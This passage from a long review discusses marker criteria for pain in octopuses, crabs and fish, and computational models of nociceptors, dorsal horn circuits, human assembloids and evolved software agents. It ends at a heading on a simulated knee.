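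The team started from a list of criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. The list required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might use other transmitters for the same purpose. Any response "functionally similar" to a human's also counted, though a reflex could meet that criterion, and so did any response that persisted. A persistent response is not enough to show pain either, because jellyfish and sea anemones show sensitisation and have no central nervous system.

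The table gives the new criteria and the team's confidence that octopuses and true crabs meet them.

| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Have receptors sensitive to noxious stimuli | Very high | High |
| Integrative brain regions | Combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| Connections | Have pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low |
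| Drug effects | Respond differently to noxious stimuli under painkillers, anaesthetics or its own transmitters | High | Very high |
| Trade-offs | Weigh a noxious stimulus against a reward | Medium | Low |
| Self-protection | Tend or guard the injured part of the body in a flexible way | Very high | Very high |
| Learning | Learn associations involving noxious stimuli, beyond habituation and sensitisation | Very high | High |
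| Valuing relief | Seek out a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | High | Very low |

The first four criteria concern the nervous system, and the last four concern behaviour beyond reflex. "Flexible" means the animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, depending on its situation. A sea anemone's reflex may weaken when another anemone is nearby, but this flexibility is too simple to count. The trade-off criterion therefore requires evidence that the animal compares harm and reward on a common scale.

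"Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" leaves a little. "Medium" means there are concerns about the reliability of the evidence, and "low" means there is little evidence either way. The team then counts the criteria with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence and two as some evidence. With fewer than two, sentience is unknown or unlikely. Octopuses scored seven and true crabs five. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any.

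### How the octopus earned its grades

The grades apply to octopuses as a group, but much of the evidence comes from the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, describes experiments in which severed arms from this species pulled away from a pinch, fresh water or acetic acid but not from a gentle touch or seawater. Other researchers found neurons in the arm that fired only in response to blows and pinches. These findings are excellent evidence that the octopus has nociceptors, but very poor evidence that it feels pain, because a severed arm has no connection to the brain.

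The common octopus also has integrative brain regions. Its brain contains about 170 million nerve cells, and the vertical lobe, which is important in learning and memory, receives signals from the eyes, arms, mouth and body. In a maze, octopuses can combine what they see with information from an arm to guide that arm.

It is less certain that nociceptive signals reach the vertical lobe. Electrodes on the nerves leading to the brain have recorded signals after an injury, but nobody has traced those signals into the lobe. Anatomists have mostly assumed that the known pathways to it carry nociceptive information.

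The behavioural evidence includes a 1971 observation that octopuses learn to avoid hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones on their shells. Robyn Crook's experiment with acid and lidocaine provides evidence for several criteria: connections, drug effects, self-protection and valuing relief.

This overlap is a problem for a method that counts criteria. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword to the 2021 review, asked whether drug effects and valuing relief tend to occur together. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that octopuses feel pain at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If octopuses show a marker that is three times as likely in animals that feel pain as in other animals, the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A second, independent marker of the same strength raises the probability to about 69%. But if the second marker always comes with the first, the probability stays at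 43%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because there is no independent list of animals that feel pain.

### What a missing study means

True crabs scored "very low" on valuing relief because there was almost no evidence. Birch and colleagues were not confident that any of the animals they reviewed failed any criterion, so new studies can change the grades considerably. Crabs scored "low" on connections in 2021, before Kasiouras and colleagues recorded from the crab's central nervous system. Their recordings strengthen the case for these connections but do not show which brain regions received the signals.

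A sound study might find that injured crabs showed no interest in an effective anaesthetic, despite having every chance to learn where to get it. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding distinguishes two views on whether such a result would count against pain. On the "symmetry" view, an animal that lacks enough markers is probably not conscious. On the "asymmetry" view, missing markers show nothing, because consciousness might work differently in other species. Branding illustrates the asymmetry view with someone who studies only corkscrews and concludes that opening a wine bottle requires a screw. A guest then arrives with a device that pushes the cork out with compressed air.

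If a marker is evidence of pain, it is more common in animals that feel pain than in those that do not. Its absence is then evidence against pain, so the asymmetry view cannot be strictly correct. That evidence can be very weak, however. If 10% of species that feel pain have a marker and 1% of other species do, finding it multiplies the odds of pain by 10, while establishing its absence multiplies them by about 0.91. If nobody has tested for the marker, the odds do not change.

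### Testing the criteria on a spinal cord without a brain

The behavioural criteria are meant to exclude reflexes. One way to check this is to ask which criteria an isolated spinal cord could meet, since few researchers think such a cord feels anything.

The learning criterion is the hardest to defend. James Grau's rats, whose spinal cords had been cut, learned to keep a leg flexed when extending it brought a shock. Read literally, the 2021 wording covers these rats, because it accepts "novel ways of avoiding noxious stimuli" learned through reinforcement. A defender could fairly reply that flexing the leg was not novel, but this makes the criterion stricter by requiring the animal to learn an action that the noxious stimulus does not itself produce, as shore crabs did when they walked to a different shelter.

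The spinal cord alone can also produce some self-protective behavior, which weakens such behavior as evidence of pain. A frog without a brain wipes an irritant off its skin, and in 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported that it still aims correctly after the experimenter moves the irritated limb. The spinal cord must therefore track where on the body the irritant is, which is much of what the self-protection criterion was meant to detect. Tending a wound for days, or stopping to deal with a predator and then returning to the wound, would be harder to attribute to the spinal cord.

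Drug effects alone are weak evidence of pain, because morphine suppresses even reflexes that involve only the spinal cord, and a local anaesthetic stops any reflex whose sensory nerve it numbs.

Trade-offs and valuing relief are the hardest responses to explain without a brain. An isolated nerve cord receives no information about the sweetness of sugar or the pattern on a chamber wall, and it cannot steer an animal towards either. Bumblebees choosing between feeders and octopuses choosing the chamber paired with lidocaine must be using their brains, but these choices don't establish whether they feel anything.

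The test depends on the assumption that the spinal cord does not feel. People with complete spinal injuries report no sensation in legs that still flex, but only the brain can report, so a feeling confined to the cord would go unreported. In the 1850s, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw headless frogs tuck a pulled leg under the belly and took their movements as signs of discomfort and fear (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021, *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*). Few physiologists now agree with him, but the frogs' behaviour alone does not prove him wrong.

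### Pain-like states

Edgar Walters, a neurobiologist known for his work on the sea slug *Aplysia*, proposes studying pain-like states. Such a state begins with actual or threatened injury, carries information about that injury, and motivates the animal to avoid its source both immediately and in the future. Experimenters can measure how such a state affects behaviour without deciding whether the animal feels anything. Walters thinks these effects on behaviour were probably what natural selection acted on when pain mechanisms evolved.

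In *Aplysia*, a strong pinch or shock makes the animal withdraw, release ink and escape, and it suppresses competing behaviour. Repeated shocks can leave the animal more responsive for days or weeks. This sensitisation alone is not enough to count as a motivational state, because adding serotonin to a nociceptor and a motor neuron in a dish strengthens the connection between them in a similar way. A better case needs evidence that the injury changes the animal's priorities, for example how much food it will give up to avoid the place where it was hurt.

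Walters finds similar responses to injury in cephalopods, crustaceans and insects. *Sentience, Pain, and Anesthesia in Advanced Invertebrates*, a 2019 editorial, interprets these responses as implying functional awareness of injury. "Functional" here means that the animal's nervous system uses the information, whether or not the animal feels anything. Both believers and sceptics about pain in these animals can accept the results of Walters's approach. But a government cannot use those results to determine which animals can suffer without a further argument connecting the motivational state to feeling.

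### Whether fish need a cortex to feel pain

Sceptics about fish pain argue mainly from brain anatomy. James Rose argued in 2002 that fish cannot feel pain because they have no neocortex. Brian Key similarly concluded in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that fish lack the neural architecture responsible for pain in humans.

In humans, there is strong evidence that sensation depends on the cortex. Wounds to it can abolish particular sensations, and damage to the primary visual cortex can cause blindness. Birds, like fish, have no six-layered neocortex. The dorsal pallium of birds has a similar pattern of connections, but its cells form clusters instead of layers. Birch and colleagues report wide agreement that birds are sentient, so the layers cannot be essential to sentience. Fish are a harder case because no part of their brain resembles the neocortex as closely as the dorsal pallium of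 birds does.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker went further and argued that the midbrain can support consciousness without a cortex. He cited children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing but respond to some of what happens around them. Key and colleagues reply that these children often keep some cortex, and that Merker recorded his impressions of five of them without analysing brain scans or systematically testing their senses. They add that removing the main visual area of the midbrain in rodents and primates has only modest effects on visual consciousness. These objections seriously weaken Merker's evidence, but they do not show that a fish's midbrain does no more than a human's does.

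Those who argue that fish feel pain also appeal to multiple realisation, the idea that different physical structures can produce the same mental state. The philosopher Matthias Michel argued in 2019 that this cannot settle the dispute, because we would already need to know which animals feel pain to know which differences between brains matter. Sceptics face the same difficulty, since they need a reason to think that what is necessary for pain in humans is also necessary in fish. The lack of a cortex is therefore some evidence against pain in fish, but far from proof.

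### Key, Zalucki and Brown's requirement

Key and colleagues later shifted their argument from brain regions to computations, saying that an animal's nervous system must be able to perform certain operations for it to feel pain, but that no particular region has to be present in every animal. Their reason for setting behaviour aside goes back to the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who removed the forebrains of frogs and found that they sat motionless and ignored prey even when starved. Goltz concluded that an animal that does not respond to a stimulus probably does not feel it, but that a response proves nothing about feeling.

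The computations they require involve forward models, which are circuits that learn to predict the output of another circuit from its input. Their scheme has three levels:

1. A sensory pathway encodes a stimulus, S, and produces a response, R, which may be a movement or activity elsewhere in the brain.
2. A separate forward model receives a copy of S and predicts the response: P₁ = f(S). Another circuit calculates the error, R − P₁, and uses it to correct the model.
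3. A second forward model predicts P₁, drawing on information from the rest of the brain. Its prediction, P₂, goes out to many brain regions, and the error P₁ − P₂ corrects the model.

In a hypothetical example, a burn makes the sensory pathway fire at 12 spikes per second. The first model predicted 10, so the error is 2, and after adjustment it predicts a higher rate for the next similar burn. The second model might also account for the animal fleeing, which changes what the first model should predict.

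Key and colleagues argue that one forward model is not enough, because the cerebellum uses such models to control movement and people do not need a cerebellum to be aware. They consider even the complete scheme only a necessary condition for feeling. They conclude that flies cannot feel pain because the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections the scheme requires. They also concede that their model may be deficient and that they have not proved that insects lack experience. Key and Brown had already used a similar argument to conclude that cephalopods do not feel pain, so the octopus fails their requirement even though it earns the best grade under the eight criteria.

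The argument is weakest in its step from the human brain to forward models. Lesions show that parts of the cortex are necessary for human experience, but not that the cortex produces experience by predicting its own processing. A different account of what the cortex contributes might rule out pain in different animals.

Key and colleagues also rely on behaviour more than their objection allows. They claim that rodents and monkeys keep most of their visual consciousness without the visual midbrain, but the only possible evidence for this is how the animals behave. Human speech is a motor response too. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, make a related point about crows, whose brain activity differs when they signal that they have seen something. That activity is evidence about consciousness only if the trained signal counts as a report of experience. Since everyone has to rely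 on some behaviour, it is more useful to debate which behaviour to trust.

### Criticisms and revisions since 2025

The most serious recent criticism is of the human experiments behind many of the markers. To find out what requires consciousness, psychologists compare stimuli that people notice with stimuli that they don't, which are often very faint or brief. If people fail to learn from an unnoticed stimulus, researchers may infer that this kind of learning requires consciousness. Michel objects that most such studies show only that a function works less well when the sensory signal is degraded, which would be expected whether or not consciousness contributes to it.

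In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recommends Michel's paper to anyone who treats trace conditioning (learning to connect two stimuli separated by a gap in time) as a marker, but he disputes one of its central claims. One reason for caution about the criticism is that if a strong signal is part of what makes a stimulus conscious, holding its strength constant would remove part of what the experiment was meant to study. For pain, researchers could look for painful and painless trials with the same nociceptor firing and see which behaviours differ.

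Michel's criticism also applies to the latest version of the eight criteria. Schnell and colleagues tightened the learning criterion so that linking two overlapping stimuli no longer suffices. They also gave more weight to trace conditioning, reversal learning (adjusting when the rule changes) and instrumental learning (learning from the results of one's own actions). This excludes the simplest associations, which humans may learn unconsciously. But Michel disputes the case for trace conditioning, and Grau's findings in rats weaken the case for instrumental learning unless the animal has to learn a new action.

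The published review, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), lists octopuses as meeting six criteria, one fewer than in 2021. Cuttlefish rose from four to six and squid from four to five, while nautiluses stayed at one. The review describes the evidence for squid as "substantial", although five criteria would have counted as "strong" in 2021. The totals roughly summarise expert judgement, and small differences between them mean little.

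Other critics doubt that anyone can choose markers without a theory of consciousness. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) argues that without a theory there is little reason to think a marker reliable, but that starting with one may exclude animals by definition. For example, Andrews has argued that the worm *C. elegans* also meets enough of the 2021 criteria to count as a serious candidate. Someone sure that worms feel nothing will conclude that the criteria are too lenient. Andrews instead recommends assuming that all animals are conscious and studying how their consciousness differs. One reason, given in Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, is that nobody knows how many neurons or what kind of nervous system consciousness requires. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rule worms out, but it gives little support for assuming that they feel pain.

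Elwood proposes a partial way to choose markers of pain without a full theory. As *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* explains, he asks what pain would add to a reflex. A reflex stops immediate damage, whereas pain should reduce future damage and help the animal recover, so guarding a wound is a better marker than withdrawal. This approach gives a reason for each marker but assumes that an unfelt state could not motivate the same protective behavior.

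A poor result may also reflect a badly chosen task. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) notes that many laboratory tests require long training and may not suit an animal's natural behavior. Evidence that a species can feel pain does not establish that a particular animal is in pain now. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) treats these as separate questions, the second of which needs evidence about the animal's present state. An octopus's high score does not show that it suffers whenever its nociceptors fire, just as a wounded soldier does not always feel pain.

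Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023) suggest looking for both conscious and unconscious processing in the same animal, as researchers do in people. Mice may provide such a contrast, because silencing nociceptive neurons in the amygdala reduced their attempts to escape but left paw withdrawal intact. However, researchers still have to rely on the comparison with humans to call the escape conscious and the withdrawal unconscious.

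## Models of nociceptors and nociceptive circuits

A computer model of a nociceptor is a set of equations that calculate when the cell would fire. The modeller supplies a stimulus, such as a falling temperature, and properties of the cell, such as how readily its sodium channels open. The computer then calculates the voltage across the membrane in small time steps, and the modeller compares the resulting spikes with recordings from real neurons. Models of the dorsal horn link many simulated neurons, so that a spike in one changes the voltage in others.

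A researcher can change one channel or synapse in a model and leave everything else the same, which is rarely possible in an animal. But a match with recordings is weak evidence for the model if the modeller adjusted it to fit them. A better test is to compare the model with recordings that were not used to build it.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model ignores individual channels. Input current raises the voltage, charge leaks away, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the model counts one spike and returns the voltage to its resting level. Between spikes, the voltage V (measured from rest) follows the equation

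tau × dV/dt = −V + RI

Here I is the input current and R is the resistance of the membrane, so RI is the voltage at which the cell would settle if it never fired. The time constant tau determines how quickly it gets there. Starting from rest with a steady input, the voltage reaches the threshold, theta, after a time of tau × ln(RI / (RI − theta)). After each spike, the cell cannot respond for a short refractory period, t_ref. Adding the two times gives the interval between spikes, and the firing rate is one divided by that interval:

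f = 1 / (t_ref + tau × ln(RI / (RI − theta)))

If RI does not exceed theta, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the cell stays silent.

If tau is 20 milliseconds, t_ref is 2.2 milliseconds, theta is 7 millivolts and RI is 10 millivolts, the interval is 2.2 + 20 × ln(10/3) = 26.3 milliseconds, and the cell fires about 38 times per second. Lowering theta to 5 millivolts shortens the interval to 16.1 milliseconds and raises the rate to about 62 spikes per second.

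| Input, RI (millivolts) | Spikes per second, theta = 7 millivolts | Spikes per second, theta = 5 millivolts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 26 |
| 8 | 23 | 46 |
| 10 | 38 | 62 |
| 15 | 68 | 97 |

If 10 millivolts represents a burn and 6 millivolts harmless warmth, the extra spikes for the burn correspond to hyperalgesia and the new response to warmth to allodynia. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any nociceptor. The firing rates are far higher than the roughly 0.5 spikes per second at which heat began to hurt in van Hees and Gybels's recordings from human C fibres.

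The firing rate in this equation depends on RI and theta only through their ratio, so making every input 40% stronger has the same effect on the rate as lowering theta from 7 millivolts to 5. Inflammation might make a nociceptor's sodium channels easier to open, which would lower theta, or it might make TRPV1 let in more current, which would raise I. A researcher who fitted this model to firing rates alone could not tell which had happened, although the two changes might call for different drugs.

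### Ion channels in a C fibre

To separate such causes, modellers give each type of channel its own equation. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley introduced the method in 1952 for the giant axon of the squid. The current through each type of channel is

current = G × (fraction open) × (V − E)

where G is the conductance with every channel open and E is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The open fraction can depend on voltage, temperature or calcium. Adding up all the currents gives the rate at which the voltage changes.

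A human C fibre is only about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, too thin for the kind of electrode that Hodgkin and Huxley put inside the squid's axon. *Ionic mechanisms of action potential propagation velocity changes in peripheral C-fibers* (Andersson, Petersson and Fransén, 2012) explains that researchers therefore rely on measuring how fast spikes travel and how much they slow down with repeated use. Even at about two spikes per second, prolonged activity can halve a C fibre's conduction speed. The slowing is strongest in sleeping nociceptors, and physiologists use it to tell types of C fibre apart.

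*Modeling activity-dependent changes of axonal spike conduction in primary afferent C-nociceptors* (Tigerholm, Petersson and colleagues, 2014) presents a detailed model of a human skin C fibre, built to explain why spikes slow down with repeated stimulation. The model's spikes travel at 0.69 metres per second, a normal speed for such a fibre, and slow down as real ones do, mainly because sodium builds up inside the fibre. Each spike lets some sodium in, and the fibre is so thin that even a small amount raises the concentration. Sodium then flows in less strongly during the next spike, so each stretch of membrane takes longer to reach threshold. An integrate-and-fire cell could not show this effect because it has no sodium concentration.

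Spikes fired in rapid succession can instead speed up, and may reach the spinal cord closer together than when they started. A related abstract, *Ionic mechanisms of post spike excitability changes during high-frequency firing rates*, attributes this partly to potassium that collects just outside the fibre and weakens the current that opposes the next spike. Its model also predicted that less sodium would enter through NaV1.7 relative to NaV1.8. Recordings from small sensory neurons in rats showed a shift in that direction, but they support the prediction only loosely because they came from cell bodies and the method for separating the currents does not isolate NaV1.7 from every other sodium channel.

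Models can also indicate which channels matter most. *Reverse-engineered models reveal differential membrane properties of autonomic and cutaneous unmyelinated fibers* describes raising and lowering each property of a skin C fibre model by 50%. Changing NaV1.8 altered conduction speed, spike duration and the current needed to start a spike, each by more than 10%. Changing NaV1.7 also altered the current needed to start a spike. The NaV1.8 result agrees with the evidence from drug experiments that this channel helps start spikes as well as shape them.

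Different faults can make a nociceptor fire too much. *Mathematical models for pain* (Lang, Lundh and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) describes a 2012 model by Rho and Prescott in which several small molecular changes together made a normal neuron fire repetitively. In *Diabetes-Induced Amplification of Nociceptive DRG Neuron Output*, extra T-type calcium channels in the cell body were enough to increase the number of spikes sent to the spinal cord. A drug that blocks one channel may therefore help some patients but not others with the same symptoms. *A modelling study to dissect the potential role of voltage-gated ion channels* (Maxion, Kutafina and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of model to changes in conduction in people with small fibre neuropathy, a disease of thin nerve fibres.

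### Cold nociceptors in the fruit fly larva

Fruit fly larvae allow a more direct test, because researchers can cool an identified nociceptor and record its spikes. In *Transient and Steady-State Properties of Drosophila Sensory Neurons Coding Noxious Cold Temperature*, Maksymchuk, Sakurai and colleagues (2022) recorded from 66 C3da neurons, the larva's main cold receptors. When the temperature fell to 10°C within seconds, 44 of them showed an early peak in firing and then slowed, typically from just under 3 spikes per second to about 1. When the same cooling took about two minutes, only 4 of 36 neurons showed an early peak.

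The team's model has seven currents, one of which responds to cold:

I_TRP = G × m × h × (V − E)

Cold increases m, which opens the channels, and calcium reduces h, which closes them. In the standard version, m reaches half its maximum at about 17°C and adjusts within a few milliseconds, whereas h takes around 10 seconds to adjust. A sudden drop in temperature therefore opens the channels before calcium can close them, and the current peaks. Calcium then enters, h falls and the firing slows. If the temperature drops slowly, h falls while m is still rising, so there is no distinct peak.

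Nobody had measured how the larva's cold-sensitive TRP channels open and close, so the team combined them into one current and adjusted it to fit the recordings. The team then made versions of the model, each with settings from a real neuron's response to slow or stepwise cooling, and exposed them to fast cooling. An early peak appeared in 15 of the 22 versions based on slow cooling (68%) and 12 of the 26 based on stepwise cooling (46%), compared with 67% of the real neurons.

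This is encouraging, but the test was not fully independent, because the team had used the decline in firing after fast cooling to set the speed of h. The variation among model versions also didn't match the variation among real neurons. Among real neurons with a peak, the standard deviation of the later, steady rate was 73% of the mean, but among the model versions it was 41% to 49%. The height of the peak varied more among the model versions than among the neurons. Differences in TRP channels can explain some of the variety among C3da neurons, but other cell properties must contribute.

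Maksymchuk, Sakurai and colleagues (2023), in *Cold-Temperature Coding with Bursting and Spiking Based on TRP Channel Dynamics*, then examined bursts, which are groups of spikes less than 0.2 seconds apart. The model switched from single spikes to bursts when the temperature fell faster than about 1.3°C per second, whatever the final temperature. This suggests that bursts signal how fast the larva is cooling, while single spikes also carry information about how cold it is. Of the model versions with different TRP settings, 47.3% produced bursts, close to the 53% of real neurons that did so during fast cooling. But 17 of 37 real neurons also produced occasional bursts when cooled at only about 0.12°C per second, so the boundary between single spikes and bursts is less sharp in the animal than in the standard model.

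Separate ion channels also help to explain why larvae with a defective Trpm channel contract less in the cold than normal larvae, even though their cold receptors contain more calcium. Maksymchuk, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling of TRP channel mediated noxious cold sensation in Drosophila sensory neurons*, assumed that the mutant neurons compensate by increasing the current through another channel, Pkd2. The larger current lets in extra calcium, which opens potassium channels, and the potassium that leaves through them suppresses firing. If this is right, brighter calcium signals do not always mean more spikes. That matters because many experiments on larvae, including Patel and colleagues' work on the cold circuit, use calcium to measure neural activity.

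### Networks of the dorsal horn

Lang and colleagues searched for papers on the mathematics or computation of pain published before 2020 and found 31 that qualified. Only 13 presented a model of how nociception or pain arises, and most of the rest classified data as "pain" or "no pain". The earliest model, from 1981, covered the pathway from the skin to the cortex and had more than 70 parameters. In 1989 Britton and Skevington expressed Melzack and Wall's gate control theory in three equations, but they took hardly any of their values from measurements.

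In *Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn*, Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022) based their network much more closely on data. A-beta, A-delta and C fibres supply the input, at firing rates matched to recordings. The output comes from projection neurons that carry the receptor for substance P and send signals to the brain. The team adjusted the strength of the synapses until these neurons responded to a range of pressures as real ones do, according to *Spinal Dorsal Horn Network Model* (Medlock and Sekiguchi, 2022), which accompanies the code.

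Many combinations of synaptic strengths can give the same output. In a hypothetical example, nociceptors fire at 40 spikes per second and the projection neuron fires at 30. One model might multiply the input by 1 for excitation and by 0.25 for inhibition, giving 40 − 10 = 30. Another might use 1.5 and 0.75, giving 60 − 30 = 30. Their outputs differ only when somebody removes the inhibition, which raises the output to 40 in the first model and 60 in the second.

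Medlock and colleagues therefore weakened inhibition in their network and deleted particular types of neuron, and the output changed in ways consistent with animal experiments. This is much better evidence for the model than the original fit, because a network with the wrong balance of excitation and inhibition would probably have failed this test. The model can then predict which neurons and synapses most affect the signal to the brain. Although it fits responses to pressure, it may not respond correctly to heat or irritant chemicals, which activate a different mixture of nociceptors.

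Several network models suggest that a loss of inhibition can cause hypersensitivity. In *Reduction in inhibitory control is sufficient to generate hyperalgesia* (Sousa, Szucs and Aguiar, 2013), weaker inhibition alone exaggerated the response to noxious input. *Network model of nociceptive processing in the superficial spinal dorsal horn* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain of excitatory neurons that links touch fibres to a projection neuron that normally responds only to noxious stimuli. Inhibitory neurons usually block this chain. When they fail, touch can activate the projection neuron, as in allodynia.

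The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them share an assumption about inhibition. As *A Computational Model for Pain Processing in the Dorsal Horn* points out, they start from the gate theory's idea that touch fibres suppress nociceptive signals. The models also show only that losing inhibition could cause hypersensitivity. Lowering the threshold in a single integrate-and-fire cell produces a similar change, and an injured animal may have both reduced inhibition and lower thresholds.

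In 2014 Boström and colleagues published a model of phantom limb pain. They assumed that cut nociceptors fire spontaneously and showed how this could reorganise the cortex and cause the pain. Lang and colleagues object that the result was to be expected from such strong assumptions. The objection is sound, although one of them, Ortiz-Catalan, has a rival theory of phantom pain. The model cannot help to settle whether the pain starts in the nerves, as Marshall Devor's injections suggest, because it assumes that it does.

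Chafaï, Delrocq and colleagues (2023), in *Dual contribution of ASIC1a channels in the spinal processing of pain information*, studied wind-up in neurons deep in the dorsal horn of rats. Two venom peptides that block the acid-sensing channel ASIC1a reduced wind-up, and a model with this channel reproduced the effect. The model also predicted that very strong ASIC1a currents would reduce wind-up too, because of the extra calcium. The team tested this prediction with a coral snake toxin that opens the channels, and wind-up did decrease.

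### A sensory pathway grown from human cells

Researchers can also build part of the nociceptive pathway out of living cells. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi, Sergiu Pasca and colleagues at Stanford turned human skin cells into stem cells and grew them into four kinds of organoid, small balls of neural tissue. These represented the dorsal root ganglion, the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was about 2.5 millimetres across and contained nearly a million cells.

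The team placed the four organoids in a row. After about 100 days they had fused into a strip roughly a centimetre long, which the researchers call an assembloid. Neurons had grown from each organoid into the next and formed working connections. Waves of activity began to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end without any stimulus, and adding capsaicin to the sensory organoid triggered waves immediately.

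The researchers then changed NaV1.7 in the sensory neurons. A mutation that makes people hypersensitive to pain made the waves more frequent. When the researchers disabled NaV1.7, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical but no longer drove the rest of the strip in a coordinated way. Goldman reports that the synchronised waves vanished, while Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, says that synchrony diminished.

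This result bears on the dispute over people born without working NaV1.7. It suggests that human neurons without the channel, like those in MacDonald and colleagues' mice, can fire but fail to pass on the signal. In the mice, the body's own opioids seem to be responsible. The result doesn't show whether this is also true of the human neurons, but adding naloxone to the dish would test it. The result also doesn't rule out a loss of nerve endings in the skin, since the dish contains no skin.

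Pasca's team did not have to specify how the neurons connect, whereas a dorsal horn model contains only the connections its makers put in. The tissue can therefore reveal a mechanism nobody thought to include, as it did when the waves lost their synchrony. However, the researchers cannot read the voltage of every cell, or set the strength of one synapse and repeat the experiment with everything else unchanged, as they could in a model.

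The strip is a poor model of the nerve itself because it is so short. The scientist Guo-li Ming told Hamilton (2025) that signals in the dish travel a fraction of an inch, while those from a person's foot travel about a metre to the spinal cord. If a C fibre slows from 1 to 0.8 metres per second, its signal arrives 250 milliseconds later over a metre but only 2.5 milliseconds later over a centimetre. Activity-dependent slowing, which Tigerholm and colleagues' model reproduces, would therefore hardly affect the timing in an assembloid.

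The cells also correspond to an early stage of fetal development. The strip has no blood vessels or immune cells, so it lacks much of what sensitises nociceptors after an injury. Its route to the somatosensory cortex resembles the lateral pathway, but it has no amygdala or anterior cingulate cortex. Pasca says that assembloids do not "feel" any pain because the signals would need further processing in other parts of the brain. This is an inference from the missing regions, since the experiment measured only neural activity.

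Drug companies usually test possible painkillers on animals or individual nerve cells (Michigan Public, 2025). A connected pathway could reveal effects that don't appear in single cells. *Decoding Pain* reports such an effect in a simpler culture of mouse neurons, with sensory neurons in one compartment and dorsal horn neurons in another. Blocking NaV1.7 and NaV1.8 reduced transmission between them, but not after the researchers had cut the sensory neurons' fibres. If human neurons behave the same way, a drug that relieves pain after surgery could do less for pain from damaged nerves.

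Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist who was not involved in the Stanford study, told Sitaraman that she would like to see a version of the model with descending pathways. The current model has no brainstem through which the cortical organoid could strengthen or weaken the signals that reach it.

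## Nociception in simulated organisms

In a simulated organism, a damage signal changes what the body does, and the body's movements change the next signal. A model of only a nociceptor or a dorsal horn circuit lacks this loop and produces a train of spikes. A designer can program the damage signal, it can evolve over many generations, or a researcher can copy an animal's connectome and stimulate the neurons that carry the signal in the animal. Researchers can use programmed signals to study how much a body gains from having one, and evolved signals to study when selection favours one. Testing whether an animal's own connections are enough to turn a noxious stimulus into protective behaviour requires a copied connectome.

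### Agents that evolve to rest

Acerbi and Parisi (2007), in *The Evolution of Pain*, bred software organisms that had to find food and were occasionally damaged. Each organism lived for 500 time steps on a square with five pieces of food. A small neural network controlled the organism. Two inputs gave the distance and direction of the nearest food, and two outputs set how far the organism turned and how far it moved. A third input, which the researchers call the pain unit, connected directly to both outputs and was 1 when the body was damaged and 0 otherwise.

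In the first simulation, the signal was fixed and only the response could evolve. Connection strengths were random at first. An organism gained 1 point for each piece of food and lost 2 points whenever it moved while the pain unit was on. The 20 best of every 100 organisms had five offspring each, which inherited their parent's connections with occasional mutations. After 1,000 generations, the organisms stopped moving on 90% of the steps when the pain unit was on. They stopped on only about 15% of all steps, roughly how often they were damaged, so they had not just become inactive. The connection from the pain unit to the movement output had become strongly inhibitory, while the connection to the turning output stayed near zero because turning was not penalized.

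The scoring made this result very likely. An organism damaged on 15% of its 500 steps would lose 150 points by moving on every damaged step, while the paper's fitness graphs go no higher than 50. Acerbi and Parisi write that resting speeds up healing, but in the program damage lasted 20 steps whatever the organism did, and the penalty for moving represented slower healing. The paper gives the chance of damage as 0.01% per step, which must be a mistake, because the organisms would then be damaged only about 0.2% of the time. A chance of 1% fits the reported figures.

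The researchers then let the signal evolve. Each organism inherited a "noise gene" that determined how much random noise obscured the pain signal. The gene ranged from 0 to 1 and began between 0.9 and 1, so at first the signal carried almost no information. Within about 200 generations the average had fallen below 0.1, and the organisms ended up about as fit as in the first simulation. They took somewhat longer to reach that fitness, because a reliable signal and a network that responds to it are each useful only when the other is present. Selection can evidently produce both together. But the connection between body and network existed from the start, so evolution only had to remove the noise. The simulation leaves open the harder question of how a body without any damage signal might acquire one.

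The pain unit also does much less than a nociceptor. It is either on or off, so it cannot encode how severe the damage is, and it responds only to damage that has already happened. Because damage occurs at random, the organism cannot learn or evolve to avoid it. The organism's behaviour is closer to resting a sprained ankle than to pulling a hand off a hot pan.

Evolution can also determine whether an injured animal shows its injury. Williams, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior*, simulated agents that could not forage for a fixed time after an injury unless another agent helped them. Only agents that displayed pain could receive help, and both displaying pain and helping used energy. With the default settings, 60% of runs ended with a population that hid pain and ignored it in others, while 24% ended with one that displayed pain and helped. When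 healthy agents could steal energy from injured agents that displayed pain, the displays disappeared. Injury stopped agents from foraging whether or not they displayed pain, so an animal may show no pain behaviour because showing an injury is disadvantageous, not because it lacks an internal signal.

### A damage signal for a simulated knee

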